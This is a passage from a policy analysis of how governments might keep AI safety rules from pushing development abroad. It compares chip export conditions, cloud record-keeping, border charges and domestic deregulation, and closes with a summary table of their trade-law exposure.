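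The bill therefore tries to stop a moratorium at home from moving data centres abroad. But to count as comparable, another country's laws would also have to prevent job losses and higher electricity bills and guarantee union jobs in new data centres, so probably no country would qualify at first, not even close allies. Foreign governments would have to copy an American programme that Congress had not yet enacted. The United States initially lost the shrimp dispute partly because it made a similar demand. A narrower condition, such as independent tests and secure storage of model weights, would be easier to meet and to defend.

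The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to that. It would have let companies store the weights of advanced closed models abroad only if they were headquartered in a small group of trusted countries and used data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

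The current rules depend on nationality instead of safety. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against companies from embargoed countries, including China, that train models on American chips in data centres elsewhere. Its new rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Exporters will also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A January Commerce rule already required some exporters to identify their customers' remote users (Mayer Brown, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the new rule closes loopholes China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The Information's *Chinese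 AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the effect as a severe squeeze on Chinese developers.

These checks could also support a safety rule. A data centre that already has to identify its customers could keep records of large training runs and ask for evidence of outside tests. Under the current rules, American laboratories can buy chips and Chinese ones cannot, regardless of whether they run or pass any tests. Ansari draws on proposals for cloud companies to keep records and enforce rules for governments. This is easier for training, where a few identifiable customers rent many chips for months, than for everyday use, where computers send huge numbers of small requests and monitoring threatens users' privacy.

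Conditions on chips are the only measure that lets a government affect a foreign laboratory's development work without the consent of that laboratory's customers or government. They are less effective when the developer can buy Chinese chips or train a dangerous model on a small number of machines, and they cannot affect weights that are already public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once a developer has lost control of the weights, controls work only at the right chokepoints. Export bans generally need a security exception under WTO law, and China filed a complaint about American chip controls in 2022. Chipmakers also lose sales, and countries facing new licences become less attractive places to build data centres.

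### A border charge

The EU found another way to stop its climate rules from favouring foreign factories. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism, which started charging for imports in 2026, covers goods such as steel, cement and aluminium. An importer buys certificates for the emissions from making the goods, at a price linked to the EU's own carbon market. If making a tonne of steel caused two tonnes of emissions and the carbon price is €80, the full charge is €160. If the maker has already paid €20 a tonne for its emissions at home, the importer pays €40 less. The EU is phasing the charge in as it withdraws free permits from its own factories.

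The charge works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever factory emits it, and because the EU's carbon market sets a price per tonne. AI safety has neither a unit nor a market price. A thousand untested models might do no harm and the next one might help someone cause a disaster, so a fee for each missing test would not reflect the risk.

A government could instead charge foreign developers what domestic ones spend on compliance, which was €20 million a year in the earlier example. The charge would remove the foreign firm's cost advantage and so reduce displacement, but it would let the firm pay instead of testing its models. Such a payment may be acceptable for ordinary pollution, where cuts elsewhere can make up for a firm's emissions, but a safer model elsewhere doesn't make up for a dangerous one.

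Collecting the money would be difficult too. A government could tax the price of a subscription, but free weights have no price, and downloads don't pass through customs. From 1998 WTO members repeatedly agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, so a charge on models would reopen a long-running dispute. Even the carbon charge, which has a measurable basis, faces opposition from India, China and Russia, and Russia began a WTO case against it in May 2025. Still, the EU gives credit for a carbon price paid abroad, and an AI regulator could usefully do the same for sound tests done abroad.

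### Easing rules at home

The remaining way to close the gap is to lower the domestic standard to the foreign one. Australia did this for medical devices when it let domestic makers use the European certificates it already accepted from foreign makers. When the foreign route is good enough, making domestic firms use a slower one adds cost but little safety.

Easing the rules on domestic developers closes gaps in text and route, but it doesn't work for a gap in enforcement. If a foreign developer ignores a rule, the government can equalize the burden only by repealing it. Domestic development would then become riskier, and foreign development would be no safer. Trade law doesn't prevent easing, because WTO rules don't require a government to burden its own firms.

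Easing safety rules would probably win back few customers, because the rules explain little of the price gap between American and Chinese models. Delay also costs developers more than paperwork does. A government worried about competition should therefore speed up its safety tests, with enough staff and a firm deadline, before it considers dropping them.

The Senate draft that Stan describes would override state AI laws but give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. If that blocking power extended to foreign models, including open ones, American developers could end up with fewer separate rules and Chinese developers with more. If it covered only developers that the government could easily reach, it would repeat the asymmetry of the 2026 federal measures on a larger scale. Supporters of the California and New York laws have reason to object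 to either version, because those laws already bind foreign developers on paper.

Congress has also considered helping American developers compete without loosening any rules. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Cheap American models might reduce the use of Chinese models more than a ban would, since price is one of the main reasons companies choose Chinese models. The American models would still need the same safety test, because open models are just as hard to recall when an American company releases them.

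### The measures compared

| Measure | Gap it closes | Reaches open weights? | Reaches development-stage risk? | Exposure under trade law | Likely or actual objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test for every capable model | Text and route | Yes, if testing comes before publication | Hardly | Low | Critics of testing queues; perhaps China |
| Duties on local hosts and users | Enforcement | Yes, where a local firm uses them | Only through contracts with developers | Low if duties are neutral | Businesses that use Chinese models; China |
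| Liable representatives or deposits | Enforcement | Hardly | A little | Medium; high if only foreigners pay | Representatives; small foreign providers |
| Removal by app stores and hosts | Enforcement | Partly | No | Low if it enforces a neutral rule | Hosts; developers |
| Bans by origin | None precisely, as they also exclude safe models | Hard to enforce | No | High, except for government purchases | Technology companies; Amodei; China |
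| Certifying countries | All three, if the main countries join | Within certified countries | Yes | High unless single firms can qualify | Governments that reject outside oversight |
| Conditions on chips and cloud records | Enforcement, and text if tied to safety | Before publication only | Yes, for large training runs | High without a security exception | Chipmakers; Chinese developers |
| Border charge | Cost differences only | No | No | High | India, China and Russia oppose the carbon version |
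| Easing rules at home | Text and route | No | No, and may increase it | None | Supporters of state laws |
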